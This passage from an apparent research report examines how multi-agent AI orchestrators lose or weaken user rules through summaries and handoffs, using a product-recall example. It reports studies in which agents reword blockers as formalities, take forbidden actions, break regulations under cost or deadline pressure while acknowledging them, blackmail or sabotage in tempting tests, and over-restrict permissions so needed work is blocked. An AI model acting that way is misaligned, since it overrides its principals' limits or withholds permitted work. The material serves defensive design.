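The chance of keeping every rule falls quickly as the number of rules and summaries grows. Suppose each rule has a probability *s* of surviving one summary, and losses are independent. The probability that all *r* rules survive *n* summaries is then *s*<sup>*rn*</sup>. At the 81% retention found in the real coding sessions, five rules all survive one summary about 35% of the time and two summaries about 12% of the time.

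| Retention per summary | One rule after three summaries | All of five rules after one summary | All of five rules after two summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% (feature requirements) | 83% | 73% | 53% |
| 81% (all instructions) | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 64% (process instructions) | 26% | 11% | 1% |

If the kettle rule is typical of process instructions, it has about a one in four chance of surviving all three of the orchestrator's compaction, the brief and the subagent's compaction. This assumes that a brief loses rules at the same rate as a summary, which may be wrong.

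The assumption of independence holds fairly well for different rules in the same summary. Opus 4.6 dropped 17% of the ProgramBench rules. If losses were independent, 43% of its summaries should have lacked at least one of the three rules, and 43% did. By the same calculation, 20% of GPT-5.4's summaries should have lacked all three, and 25% did.

Safety rules can be lost when instructions are summarized repeatedly. Zerhoudi and colleagues took the instruction files of 20 real agents and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compress them by half, five times in a row, using Claude Code's compaction command. Although the model was told to keep every safety rule word for word, 53% of the rules remained after one round and 10% after five. Rules that survived the first round were more likely to survive later ones, at an average rate of about 66% per round. Some of the loss may have come from the scoring, because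 the researchers cut off any output that exceeded its length limit.

Violations build up as well. In ConstraintRot, they rose from 0% without compaction to 78% after four rounds.

In these repeated tests, agents worked from summaries of summaries, whereas a chain of handoffs may involve a different model and a different task at each step. The closest evidence on actual handoffs is Li and Wang's bank experiment, where the share of facts lost over two handoffs depended heavily on the model. If survival rates multiply, the share of rules that reaches the end of a chain can't exceed the share kept by its worst writer. If one of three orchestrators keeps only 20% of the rules, at most 20% will reach the end, even if the other two each keep 95%.

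If each agent gets the rule from a stored original instead of the previous agent's summary, an omission in one brief doesn't carry over to the next, so the number of handoffs no longer matters.

### Four ways to keep the exact words

The simplest remedy is to ask the model to copy rules verbatim, which helps but is unreliable in summaries. When Wang and colleagues added this request to a summarising prompt, Qwen3's retention of rules in long chats rose from 3.3% to 37.6%, and gpt-oss-120b's from 1.3% to 24.8%. A rule was also more likely to survive if the user stated it several times or introduced it as an important constraint. Copying should be easier when an orchestrator writes a brief, because it has to find one sentence that may still be in its context, but it can't copy a rule that an earlier summary has lost.

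Pinning means that the software keeps the rules outside the text it compacts and puts them back word for word each time, so the summarising model doesn't have to preserve them. In Chen's benchmark, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models. It also worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. Pinning didn't make agents overcautious, as they completed 99% of permitted actions with the rule pinned, compared with 90% when it was left in the full history.

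A rules file can do the same job if the software reloads it after every compaction and for every subagent. The closest evidence comes from Chen, who put policies in a system message that compaction left unchanged. Compaction didn't increase violations of those policies, but it increased them by 50 points when the same policies were given as user instructions. A file that is only stored on disk is much less effective, because the agent has to think to open it. When Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where it was, task scores did not improve.

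Both pinning and a rules file depend on someone noticing the rule, and users rarely label their rules. Extraction finds rules automatically. In the version by Wang and colleagues, a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) reads each user message as it arrives and adds any lasting instructions to a list, which the software attaches to every summary. Between 90% and 95% of rules survived, depending on the type of material. When the researchers asked a model which of two responses was right, it chose the one that obeyed the rule 93% to 96% of the time with the list and about 54% without it.

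The extractor would handle the kettle rule imperfectly. It rewrites each instruction as one standard sentence, with a short quotation as evidence, so it could narrow "contact" just as a summary might. It could also omit the user's worry about consent, because it skips background facts that don't imply a rule about behaviour. It reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a policy the agent found in a company document.

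Automatic methods generally have trouble with facts that work as rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues built a system that labels every line of an agent's instructions as a rule, a procedure, a belief, a preference or a past event. It keeps rules and procedures exactly, shortens beliefs and preferences, and reduces past events to placeholders. After five rounds, about 96% of rules remained, compared with 10% for ordinary summaries. However, the system lost about half of the beliefs and preferences when it halved the text. If the rules alone don't fit the available space, it reports a failure instead of silently cutting some of them.

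The labels can be wrong, because the model that assigns them can miss a rule phrased as a fact. For example, a medical agent has to treat "The patient is allergic to penicillin" as a prohibition. GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of the rules phrased this way, but 90% when the researchers had it estimate whether removing the line could make some action unsafe. Similarly, an orchestrator may well cut "The regulator hasn't heard about the fault yet" if it labels the line as background.

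| Remedy | What it depends on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for verbatim copying | The model that writes the summary or brief | It often omits rules anyway |
| Pinning | Software that restores the rules after each compaction | Someone has to identify the rules first |
| Rules file | Software that loads the file for every agent | Rules stated in conversation may never get into it |
| Extraction | A model that reads each message as it arrives | It may miss, reword or oversimplify a rule |

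The four work best together. When the kettle user types the rule, an extractor can flag it, and the software can store the original sentence, any explanation, and who wrote it and when. The software restores this entry after every compaction, and the orchestrator copies it into the brief of each subagent whose tools could break the rule. None of these experiments tested pinned rules in a brief, so developers shouldn't assume that a rule pinned in the orchestrator's context will reach its subagents.

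An orchestrator that divides material among agents also needs to keep each rule with everything it governs. When Zerhoudi and colleagues split 200 sets of agent instructions by topic, they separated at least one rule from material it governed in 40% of the sets. Copying each rule into every part where it applied prevented this entirely and made the text 14.5% longer on average.

A stored rule should also include the condition that ends it. The kettle rule no longer forbids anything once legal signs off, but software that restores it after every compaction will keep presenting it as current. The orchestrator should record the sign-off in the rule's entry and tell any subagent still working from the old version.

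## Keeping a requirement binding when it is reworded

In the inbox experiment, some agents deleted emails even when the summary still included the instruction to wait. A brief can still mention a rule but remove its binding force, meaning its power to stop an action. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sets out what a rule needs to govern an action. The rule has to be available when the agent acts, tied to the authority the agent is acting under, and specific enough to check against the action's effects. There also has to be a record that lets someone later work out why the action went ahead.

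The vendor summary example in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* met only part of the first condition. The agents had to send a vendor a redacted summary before a deadline, but it contained non-public material, so policy required a security review first. A model acting as reviewer recorded the missing approval as a blocker and suggested requesting approval as a safe alternative. The model that wrote the handoff reworded the blocker as "a formality that will be completed after" and added an instruction to send the summary. The next agent acknowledged that approval was still missing, but didn't treat this as a blocker and asked to send the summary.

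The same thing could happen to the kettle rule even if every statement in the brief were true. Suppose the orchestrator writes, "Legal is still working on its sign-off, which should come through this afternoon. We need working addresses by noon." Neither sentence forbids sending an email, though someone checking for the rule might think it was included because the brief mentions legal and the sign-off. Even a subagent that was certain a test email counts as "contact" could send one, because the sign-off appears only as news about another department.

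Models may be more sensitive to such rewording than people are. Park, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Deontological Keyword Bias*, had people and GPT-4o rate how clearly a sentence expressed an obligation, from 0 to 5. For sentences about duties, people's ratings averaged 4.17 with a word such as "must" and 3.11 without one. GPT-4o's average fell from 4.95 to 0.30. GPT-4o is an old model, and the question partly invites raters to judge the wording. Still, an orchestrator that drops a "must" because the duty seems obvious from context may be removing the word its subagent relies on to recognize the duty.

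### Reviewer, writer and executor

Sun and colleagues split each task in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* into three stages to find out where a rule stops being binding. A reviewer with the full record identified the blocker, a writer produced the handoff, and an executor chose an action. The executor saw the handoff, the goal, some notes and a list of possible actions, but not the full policy or whether anyone had granted approval. The tasks were invented office requests, such as exporting customer data or changing an audit log.

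The underlying permissions never changed, and the reviewer had correctly identified the blocker in all 1,296 runs of the main experiment. A forbidden action therefore couldn't result from a change in what the company allowed or from a failure to notice the problem.

In 336 of the runs, the handoff passed on the original blocker directly. None of these handoffs weakened it, which the design nearly guaranteed. No executor in these runs chose a forbidden action, though the design did not ensure that result. In the other runs, the writer worked under conditions that invited a weaker version, such as an existing plan or a series of reassuring remarks. The results therefore show how such conditions affect a rule, but they don't measure how often writers weaken one unprompted.

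### Five ways to weaken a rule

Sun and colleagues counted a blocker as deactivated if the handoff presented it as a caveat, postponed it, omitted it, or left out details the next agent needed to act on it. The table gives the main result for each kind of weakening, with an invented example from the kettle recall.

| What the writer did | What it might look like in the kettle brief | Blocker deactivated | Forbidden action |
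|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed the record over several simulated handoffs | "Clean contact list. Legal review pending." | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Fitted the rule into an existing plan | "Check addresses by noon, add legal's comments by two, send at three." | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated that the risk was low | "Everyone who has looked at this agrees that checking addresses is harmless." | 76.4% | 33.3% |
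| Left approval to the next agent | "Check with legal if you think you need to." | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Cited a past exception | "Legal was fine with emailing customers during the March recall." | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Compression can remove the limits on an approval as well as the approval requirement itself. In one example from the study, someone had approved work on a particular ticket, but the summary omitted that the approval couldn't be transferred, so the approval appeared to cover a copy of the ticket.

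A plan weakens a rule by turning it into one more task. Once the vendor summary was part of a delivery plan, the handoff treated it as ready to share after redaction, although approval was a separate requirement. The order seems to matter, since every blocker stayed binding when the handoff put it before the plan.

An agent can combine reassurance with precedent when it delegates. In another example, an agent gave an expired exception, which had covered something else, as a reason to continue, and told the next agent to raise the matter only if it still had doubts. The study's executors had no way to look up the earlier case, and a kettle subagent told about the March recall would have no way to look that up either.

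Leaving approval to the next agent led to forbidden actions about twice as often as any other method in the table, though compression deactivated more blockers. Sun and colleagues point out that the action depends on both the handoff's contents and how the executor handles them. Plausibly, a thin note leaves the executor unsure, so it may choose the safe option. An instruction to check "if you think you need to" lets the executor decide that it doesn't need to. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the compression runs simulated several stages within one response, while the runs that left approval to the next agent produced the handoff in a single stage.

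Shortening a record doesn't necessarily do much harm. When the writer compressed the record but kept its fixed format, 27.8% of blockers were still weakened, but no executor took a forbidden action. In a separate comparison of summaries, a light summary weakened a quarter of the blockers and again led to no forbidden actions. An ordinary handoff weakened all of them, and 54.2% of runs ended in a forbidden action. With heavier compression, around 80% of runs did, but those versions also described a consensus in favour of delivering, so the increase can't be attributed to length alone.

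### The four-part record

The study represents a blocker as a record with four parts: a stop status that forbids the action for now, the unmet condition that must be satisfied before the action becomes acceptable, the person or role who can resolve the problem, and a fallback that the agent is permitted to take in the meantime.

Sun and colleagues tested these parts in two ways. In one test, they added parts to 64 damaged handoffs and gave each version to two executor setups, for 128 runs per version. Without repairs, executors recognised the blocker in 6.2% of runs and took a forbidden action in 85.2%. With all four parts restored, they recognised it in 99.2% and never took a forbidden action. In the other test, the researchers used newly written handoffs and restored one part at a time. Without any repair, executors took a forbidden action in 81.2% of those runs.

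| Part of the record | In the vendor case | Forbidden action with only this part restored | Forbidden action with every part except this one restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop status | Don't send the summary | 0.0% | 7.0% |
| Unmet condition | Security review hasn't approved it | 73.4% | 0.0% |
| Who can resolve it | The security reviewers | 21.9% | 0.0% |
| Permitted fallback | Request approval | 10.9% | 0.0% |

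Telling an executor only that approval was missing barely reduced forbidden actions, while adding only the stop status eliminated them. This is good evidence that mentioning a requirement doesn't make it binding.

The 7.0% in the last column doesn't mean that the other three parts can nearly replace a stop status, because even in that version the repair inserted a statement of which action was forbidden. Adding the fallback also replaced the handoff's recommended action, so an executor might have behaved well because it had a better recommendation to follow. That can't be the whole explanation, because there were still no forbidden actions when the researchers left out the fallback and so didn't change the recommendation.

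If the stop status accounts for most of the effect, an orchestrator might write only that. The executor would then hold back without knowing what it was waiting for or whom to ask. The study counted forbidden actions, so an executor that stopped and never resumed would look like a success. In the kettle recall, that executor would leave the contact list uncleaned.

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang and colleagues also found that specific instructions protected private information better than vague warnings. In 48 tests, GPT-5-mini revealed protected information 44 times with no warning and 35 times when the handoff included "use discretion". A mild "please consider not disclosing", naming the information to protect, cut this to 6, and an outright constraint cut it to 2. The wording had to identify what the agent shouldn't do, which "use discretion" leaves the agent to work out, but it didn't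 have to be stern.

A fixed format helps only if its contents are correct. When Wang and colleagues gave agents an accurate list of who was allowed to see each fact, GPT-5-mini leaked nothing in 48 tests, but it leaked in 44 when they reversed the entries. An orchestrator that wrongly enters "cleared" as the stop status may do as much damage as one that omits the rule, and the format could make the mistake look more official.

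Models are at least good at filling in such forms. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave programming agents a ticket for reporting an obstacle they couldn't remove, with separate fields for what blocked them, what help they wanted and when work could resume. A model grader judged these three items complete in more than 99% of 3,149 tickets from eight models. The account of the agent's own progress was incomplete in 35.7%, and Chen and colleagues recommend asking for it explicitly. The agents were describing technical faults they had run into themselves, such as a read-only folder, so passing on a user's rule could be harder. The result still suggests that an orchestrator is more likely to include an item if the form asks for it.

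### A safe action can hide a damaged record

Sun and colleagues also changed the executor's instructions without repairing the damaged handoffs. A mild instruction to check for visible authorisation before acting reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to 1.6%. Three firmer versions, including one that required a request for human approval, reduced them to zero. Yet 95.3% of the handoffs were still damaged.

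The instruction works because the executor has to find the approval, and if there isn't one, it doesn't matter whether the writer considers approval "a formality". The prompts also showed the proposed action beside possible fallbacks, which probably made the safe choice easier to see. An orchestrator needs only one line in every brief to take this precaution, telling the subagent not to take an outside action unless it can point to the authorisation for it.

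But the precaution protects only the agent that receives it. Suppose the kettle list checker has this line in its brief and holds back the test email. It then passes its notes, including the remark that legal's sign-off is a formality, to the subagent writing the recall notice. If the second subagent's brief lacks the line, it may publish the notice. The first subagent behaved well but left the remark uncorrected, and anyone who had judged the system by that subagent's actions would have thought it safe.

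The study didn't pass the damaged handoffs on to a further agent, but the office tasks by Xu and colleagues provide related evidence. They call a run a "near miss" when the user's limit is lost or weakened on the way to the acting agent but no violation follows. Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol lost or weakened the limit in 44.7% of tasks, more than teams of any other single model, but rarely violated it. As the earlier comparison with GPT-5.4 Nano showed, cheaper subagents under the same supervisor were much less restrained. Of Sol's losses, 92% occurred at the first handoff, when the supervisor restated the task, so the orchestrator's brief is the best place to look for damage.

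Checking only final outputs can miss the same problem. Li and colleagues replayed 4,979 records of agents handling private data and applied a filter to the final outputs. Leaks in those outputs fell from 27.2% to 2.9% of records, but leaks in messages between agents stayed at 68.8%.

Checking actions against the user's original request is more dependable. Xu and colleagues had a separate model read the request and decide which tools the agents could use without approval, which required it and which were off limits. Software then checked every proposed action against that decision, whatever the briefs contained. This reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations but lowered task completion by 1.6 percentage points overall.

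They also tried sending the permissions down the chain, with each agent allowed to narrow them but never widen them. Unauthorised actions disappeared, but the agents narrowed the permissions too much. In the worst case, the software blocked 54.5% of the attempted calls that the job required. Completion fell by up to 36.3 points. So restating a rule at every handoff can make it too strict as well as too weak. In both experiments the software automatically approved any action that needed confirmation, so the results don't show what would happen if a person decided.

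### How far the results reach

The executor was told to stop for an explicit blocker but not for a caveat, which probably raised the headline figures. Turning a blocker into a caveat therefore gave the executor a reason to proceed, and restoring the stop status triggered its instruction to stop. An ordinary subagent has no such instructions and might well ask about a missing approval. The drop from 85.2% to 1.6% after one added check shows how much the results depend on these instructions. The finding that the handoffs were damaged is more reliable, because the researchers scored them separately from the executor's actions, and a panel of five model judges, blind to the conditions, largely agreed with the scores.

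Results also varied widely between models. Across all its runs, including those with undamaged handoffs, DeepSeek V4 Pro took a forbidden action 58.3% of the time when it reasoned before answering and 43.1% when it didn't. GPT-5.4-mini never took one, although 22.7% of its handoffs were damaged. Newer models are not necessarily more careful. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended in programming tasks more often than GPT-5.5 does, though the rates remain low. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI attributes this partly to the model treating an action as permitted unless something explicitly and unambiguously forbids it, which a caveat doesn't do.

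Another limitation is that the source always contained a real, unresolved blocker, so a writer who marked every task as blocked would have scored perfectly. Li and Wang tested for the opposite error in their bank experiment. In one scenario, a customer's name matched that of a politically exposed person, someone whose public role calls for extra checks, but the birth date and nationality showed that they were different people. With Qwen2.5-32B as orchestrator, that finding was lost in 14 of the 16 runs in which an agent discovered it, which led to needless escalation. A kettle subagent would make the same kind of mistake if its brief still said "blocked" an hour after legal had signed off.

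The tasks were also simpler than real delegation. The executor chose from a short list of actions, and someone had already marked which were forbidden, though the executor couldn't see the marks. A real subagent has to think of its own actions, and nobody has marked the test email as forbidden or allowed. Sun and colleagues measured whether a clear rule stays binding, which is close to but not the same as measuring whether an agent reads an unclear rule as intended.

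### The kettle rule in four parts

For the subagent checking the contact list, the orchestrator could write this:

| Part of the record | Entry in the brief |
|---|---|
| Stop status | Blocked. The user's words: "Don't contact customers until legal has signed off." |
| Unmet condition | Legal hasn't signed off, as of 11:40 |
| Who can resolve it | The company's legal team |
| Permitted fallback | Check addresses against past delivery records, and return any you can't confirm |

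This is clearly better than "Legal is still working on its sign-off", because the subagent knows that something is forbidden now and what would change that. The fallback may be the most useful line, because it lets the subagent finish its job by returning the doubtful addresses, without having to decide whether a test email is "contact".

However, the fallback doesn't help with the phone call to the retailer or the question about the toaster. The stop status is binding, but the subagent can't tell exactly what it applies to.

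The orchestrator could try to settle this by writing "Blocked: all messages to anyone outside the company", which would be easy to follow and check, but the rule would be the orchestrator's and not the user's. Unless the orchestrator has reason to think the user meant something that broad, the four-part format would make its guess look like an established fact.

The unmet condition is also imprecise, because the kettle user didn't specify what legal is signing off on. If legal approves only the text of the recall notice, it's unclear whether the test email can go out too. The study's ticket example raised the same question, since an approval for one thing came to cover another, but there the source record contained the answer.

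Some rules don't fit the format. Li and colleagues acknowledge that "be careful with this data" differs in kind from an access rule. They would write a rule in a checkable form only where it decides whether a critical action may go ahead, and leave the rest to policy text, human review or escalation. If the kettle user had asked the agents to be discreet with retailers, there would be no condition to wait for and nobody who could lift the rule. An orchestrator that recorded the request in this format anyway would probably write "Blocked: don't phone retailers", when the user had only wanted the call handled tactfully.

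Even when a rule fits, a firm stop has a drawback if the wording is unclear. A subagent that reads "Blocked" above the word "contact" will probably interpret "contact" as broadly as possible, since that is the safest way to obey, and leave the toaster customer without an answer.

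## Passing on the purpose of the task and the reasons for its rules

A subagent that reads "Blocked" above the word "contact" knows that it must stop, but it still has to work out what counts as contact. The orchestrator can often help more, and in fewer words, by explaining why the user wants the job done and why the user made the rule than by defining "contact" in the brief. To write a definition, it would have to predict every case that might come up.

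The two explanations help with different problems. Suppose the user has said they want to get the faulty kettles out of people's kitchens quickly, and the brief asks for a list of working addresses. The subagent finds a hotel that bought sixty of the kettles under one address, and forty owners who gave a postal address but no email. If it knows only its task, it may treat the hotel as one row among thousands and drop the forty owners as incomplete. Knowing the user's aim gives it good reason to put the hotel first and keep the forty owners, who can still be reached by letter.

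A subordinate agent can't tell from the intent alone whether it may send the test email or call the retailer. That still depends on the rationale, which could be that the regulator has to hear of the fault first or that legal is checking who consented to messages. Neither rationale helps the agent decide about the hotel, so a brief usually needs the intent as well.

### How armies pass on intent

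Military officers have long faced this problem, because the people carrying out their orders move beyond easy reach and the situation changes. Under US Army doctrine, an order therefore includes the commander's intent, a statement of the operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. The statement may also list key tasks for the whole force, such as controlling a piece of terrain, with the purpose of each. Commanders write it themselves, keep it to a brief paragraph, and deliver it in person where possible so that subordinates can ask what it means.

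Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember a commander's statement of intent, and each commander's intent must fit within that of the commander two levels up. A company commander therefore ought to know what both the battalion and brigade commanders want. In the recall, this would matter if the list checker started its own helper to look up old deliveries. The helper's brief would include the list checker's aim and the user's, preferably in the user's own words.

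Ulysses S. Grant's letter to William T. Sherman in April 1864 is a good example of the practice. Grant told Sherman to break up Joseph Johnston's army and damage the enemy's resources as far inland as he could, left the method to him, and asked to see his plan. Sherman replied within a week and added that he would keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. An orchestrator could likewise ask a subagent for a plan, rather than just a promise to follow the brief, to see how the subagent would apply it.

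Ordinary officers did less well in an experiment with four active-duty battalions, which Shattuck and Woods (2000) describe in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*. Each battalion commander received a brigade order and wrote a battalion order from it, including a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then wrote their own orders and briefed them back. According to Shattuck's *Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, each level had a week for this, and the company commanders thought they were simply practising how to write orders.

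The researchers then invented two surprises for each battalion. In one, a company couldn't complete its mission but could still achieve what the battalion commander ultimately wanted. In the other, it succeeded with unexpected ease and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to guide the response in both. Battalion commanders first said what they would expect their subordinates to do, then watched videos of the company commanders thinking aloud and judged whether the responses matched. This standard was close to the intended reading as defined here because it came from the person who had given the order.

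The battalion commanders saw a match in 17 of 32 episodes (53%). Shattuck and Woods thought this too generous. In three of the 17, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by coincidence. In three more, the two decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander accepted the response because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines". Counting those six as mismatches lowers the match rate to 34%.

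Company commanders who failed to match generally hadn't referred to the statement of intent. Some stuck to their assigned mission even when events on a neighbouring part of the battlefield threatened the larger goal, and a few refused to decide until they had more information. Sometimes the two commanders understood a technical term such as "delay" differently, as a user and a subagent might with "contact". How long the company commanders had worked for their superiors, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference. Shattuck notes that Army schools taught officers to write statements of intent but gave them almost no practice in interpreting them.

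The experiment had no group without statements of intent, so it can't show how much the statements helped. It also involved only 16 company commanders, who were adapting plans rather than interpreting rules. Still, trained people with a week to study a statement of purpose often failed to use it when they needed it. An orchestrator can reduce that risk by putting the reason for a rule next to the rule, instead of in a general paragraph about the project.

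### Why developers explain their rules

The most prominent case for giving models reasons is in Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the earlier version was a list of standalone principles, but the company came to believe that models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. Askell and Carlsmith write in the current version, *Claude's Constitution*, "we try to explain any rules we do want Claude to follow".

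They give two main reasons. A capable model, like an experienced professional, can use its own judgment once it understands what is at stake. And a model trained on an unexplained rule may learn the wrong lesson from it. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone discusses an emotional topic. A model required to follow it even when that didn't help the person might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about helping people.

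Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, its guide for developers, applies the same idea to prompts. Its example of a weak instruction is "NEVER use ellipses". The better version explains that a text-to-speech engine will read the answer aloud and can't pronounce ellipses. A model given this reason can also avoid other things that sound wrong aloud but that the instruction doesn't mention, such as a table or a row of symbols. The guide covers Anthropic's current models, but it supports this advice with an example, not measurements.

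Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports training experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in tests designed to tempt it. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned openly about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users on their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well.

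These results provide little evidence about the effect of giving a reason in a brief, because training changes the model itself, using thousands of examples, while a reason in a brief affects only one run. In *Think Before You Act*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) propose that agents reason about rules before each important action, as people do with rules they have internalised. They acknowledge that a model reasons afresh each time about a rule in its prompt rather than internalising it, so much depends on what the prompt contains. The training also concerned general ethics, which a model already knows a great deal about, but a model can't work out from ethics why this company's legal department has to sign off.

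An experiment would settle the matter if it gave a model the same rule in a prompt with and without its reason, and compared the model's decisions on borderline cases with those of the person who made the rule. Such experiments seem to be rare. The studies of wording and purpose described earlier show that models take a purpose into account, but every reader in them was told the purpose. *Think Before You Act* addresses a different question, which is how reasoning about rules compares with enforcing them from outside.

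A related experiment suggests that drawing a model's attention to a rule isn't enough to make its judgments more accurate. In *Verdict Without the Rule* (2026), five models judged whether cases complied with regulations. Asking them to quote the most relevant clause first didn't significantly improve accuracy for any of them, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did slightly worse on one group of cases. This result doesn't count against explaining rules, because a model can quote a clause without knowing the reason for it. Explaining a rule in a brief plausibly helps, but there is little direct evidence that it does.

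### When a reason becomes a price

The main evidence against giving reasons comes from *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026), which had twelve models play a company's purchasing assistant. The assistant's instructions were to keep costs down and get good delivery times, and a user asked it to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation called for purchases over $1,000 to come from suppliers certified to ISO 14001, an environmental management standard. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took seven days to deliver, while the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800 and took two.

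The researchers worded the regulation in three ways. An imperative version used the word "requires", a neutral version reported that the state had enacted an environmental regulation covering such purchases, and a permissive version added that compliance wasn't mandatory. They paired each wording with each of four penalty levels: no penalty mentioned, an unlikely audit with a $2,400 fine, a possible audit with a $4,800 fine, and a likely audit with a $7,200 fine. They tested each model 25 times on each combination. The table shows how often six of the models chose a certified supplier.

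| Model | Imperative, no fine | Imperative, small fine | Neutral, no fine | Neutral, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 96% | 96% | 68% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |

Adding a small, unlikely fine to the imperative rule cut Gemini 3 Flash's compliance from 100% to 34%. With the large fine, compliance was 100% again. Okamoto and colleagues describe the effect of penalty information as substantial in every model, but under the imperative wording the small fine had no effect on five of the twelve. One of those five was Grok, whose compliance collapsed when the same fine accompanied the neutral wording. With only 25 runs per combination, small differences could be chance, but the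 drops for Gemini and Grok are far too large for that.

The fine probably led the agent to compare the cost of breaking the rule with the cost of following it. Before the fine was mentioned, the imperative rule gave it no penalty to include in that comparison. Complying costs $2,400 more than buying from the cheapest supplier. If the chance of paying a fine *F* is *q*, the average penalty is *qF*, so breaking the rule saves money on average whenever *qF* is less than $2,400. With a fine of $2,400, breaking the rule saves money for any *q* below 1. With the large fine, it saves money only if *q* is below one third, and the prompt described an audit as likely.

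Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, because they saw the fine as a price for permission. The purchasing experiment can't fully separate this explanation from another, because the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit rose together. An agent told that an audit was "unlikely" might have concluded that the authorities didn't care much about the rule.

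Either way, the experiment tested only one kind of reason, a penalty. A penalty gives the company a reason to obey but doesn't explain what the rule protects. None of the agents learned what harm an uncertified supplier might do. In the kettle recall, a subagent told "we could be fined for each message" might weigh the fine against the consequences of a late recall. "Some of these people never agreed to get messages from us" describes the harm without giving a figure to compare. A subagent could still weigh that harm against the delay, and nobody has shown that models won't.

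Okamoto and colleagues recommend leaving penalty figures out of prompts for models like Gemini and Gemma. This is sensible for a brief too, since a subagent rarely needs to know the size of a fine to apply a rule. However, mentioning an actual penalty had the opposite effect. With the neutral wording and the small fine, Grok's compliance rose from 8% to 92% when the prompt mentioned that a similar company had been fined.

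### When the purpose of the task overrides the rule

The same experiment suggests that passing on intent carries a risk. In one condition, the company's board had adopted a policy of putting cost first, which states what the organisation wants. Five of the models complied with the neutrally worded regulation at most 4% of the time, whatever the fine. In another condition, the user mentioned an urgent deadline, and no model complied more than 9% of the time when the wording was neutral and the fine was small.

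Instructing models to follow all laws, whatever the user asked for, helped some much more than others. Across nine kinds of pressure from users, the instruction raised compliance by 76 percentage points for Grok and 7 for GLM 4.7 Flash. Under deadline pressure, compliance fully recovered only for Qwen 3.5 Flash.

Ten of the twelve models had open weights, and some stronger models might be less affected by this pressure. But a brief could easily recreate the worst condition in the experiment by combining an urgent purpose with a neutrally worded rule: "We need to get these kettles out of people's kitchens fast, so please have the addresses ready by noon. Legal is still reviewing customer contact." The orchestrator should put the rule in the imperative and say in advance that it takes priority over the deadline: "If keeping this rule makes the list late, let it be late."

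When an agent overrides a rule, its explanation usually mentions the rule. Of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified, 96% came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation. The agents typically acknowledged the rule and then recommended the cheaper supplier anyway. An orchestrator that asks each subagent to explain any decision near a rule therefore has a fair chance of finding violations, though only after they happen.

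### Wrong reasons and convenient ones

Giving a subagent the wrong reason for a rule can be worse than giving none. If the brief contains only the kettle rule, a careful subagent may notice that it doesn't know whether a test email counts. But if the orchestrator adds "because the regulator has to hear first" when the user was worried about consent, the subagent has a clear argument for sending the email and no reason to ask. Orchestrators do add false details like this, as GPT-5 did when it mistook a novel for a song.

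When the user hasn't given a reason, the orchestrator can ask for one. If the user doesn't answer, it can put both plausible reasons in the brief, which can be more useful than confidently guessing one, and allow only what would be acceptable under both. That rules out the test email, which is wrong if the issue is consent, and the call to the retailer, which is wrong if the issue is the regulator. The reply about the toaster is fine in both cases, so the orchestrator can allow it.

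A subagent that knows the correct reason for a rule may still wrongly conclude that the reason doesn't apply. Suppose the brief explains that legal is checking who consented to messages. The subagent opens a customer's record, sees a ticked box marked "consent", and concludes that it may email this person. But legal may be checking that very box because the form that produced it was faulty. The subagent doesn't know everything that the people behind the rule know, and it can't tell from the reason alone that it is missing something.

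A subagent under pressure may also use the reason for a rule as an excuse to break it. It might argue, "The rule is there to protect the regulator's position, and a retailer will hear about this soon anyway." This sounds like interpretation, but it gives the subagent a way to finish on time. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper on aligning models with a written specification, includes sample rules against this. Under these rules, a model must not redefine a rule's terms to escape it or treat a rule as less binding because nobody enforces it, and it must treat an action as potentially non-compliant when it can't be sure.

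Such rules block some bad arguments, but they don't distinguish evasions from honest readings. Even an honest reader has to decide what "contact" means to determine whether it includes a test email.

### Extending a rule and relaxing it

One possible policy treats the two directions differently. A subagent may use the reason to be more careful than the words require, but it must ask before using the reason to do something the words seem to forbid. Applied to the possible combinations, the policy looks like this:

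| | The action could cause the harm | The harm seems absent |
|---|---|---|
| The words forbid it | Don't do it | Ask first |
| The words are unclear | Don't do it, and report it | Ask first, unless a mistake would be easy to undo |
| The words allow it | Hold off and ask | Go ahead |

If the regulator has to hear first, the subagent would not phone the retailer, even if it was sure that a retailer isn't a "customer". It would ask about the test email, although it could see no harm in it.

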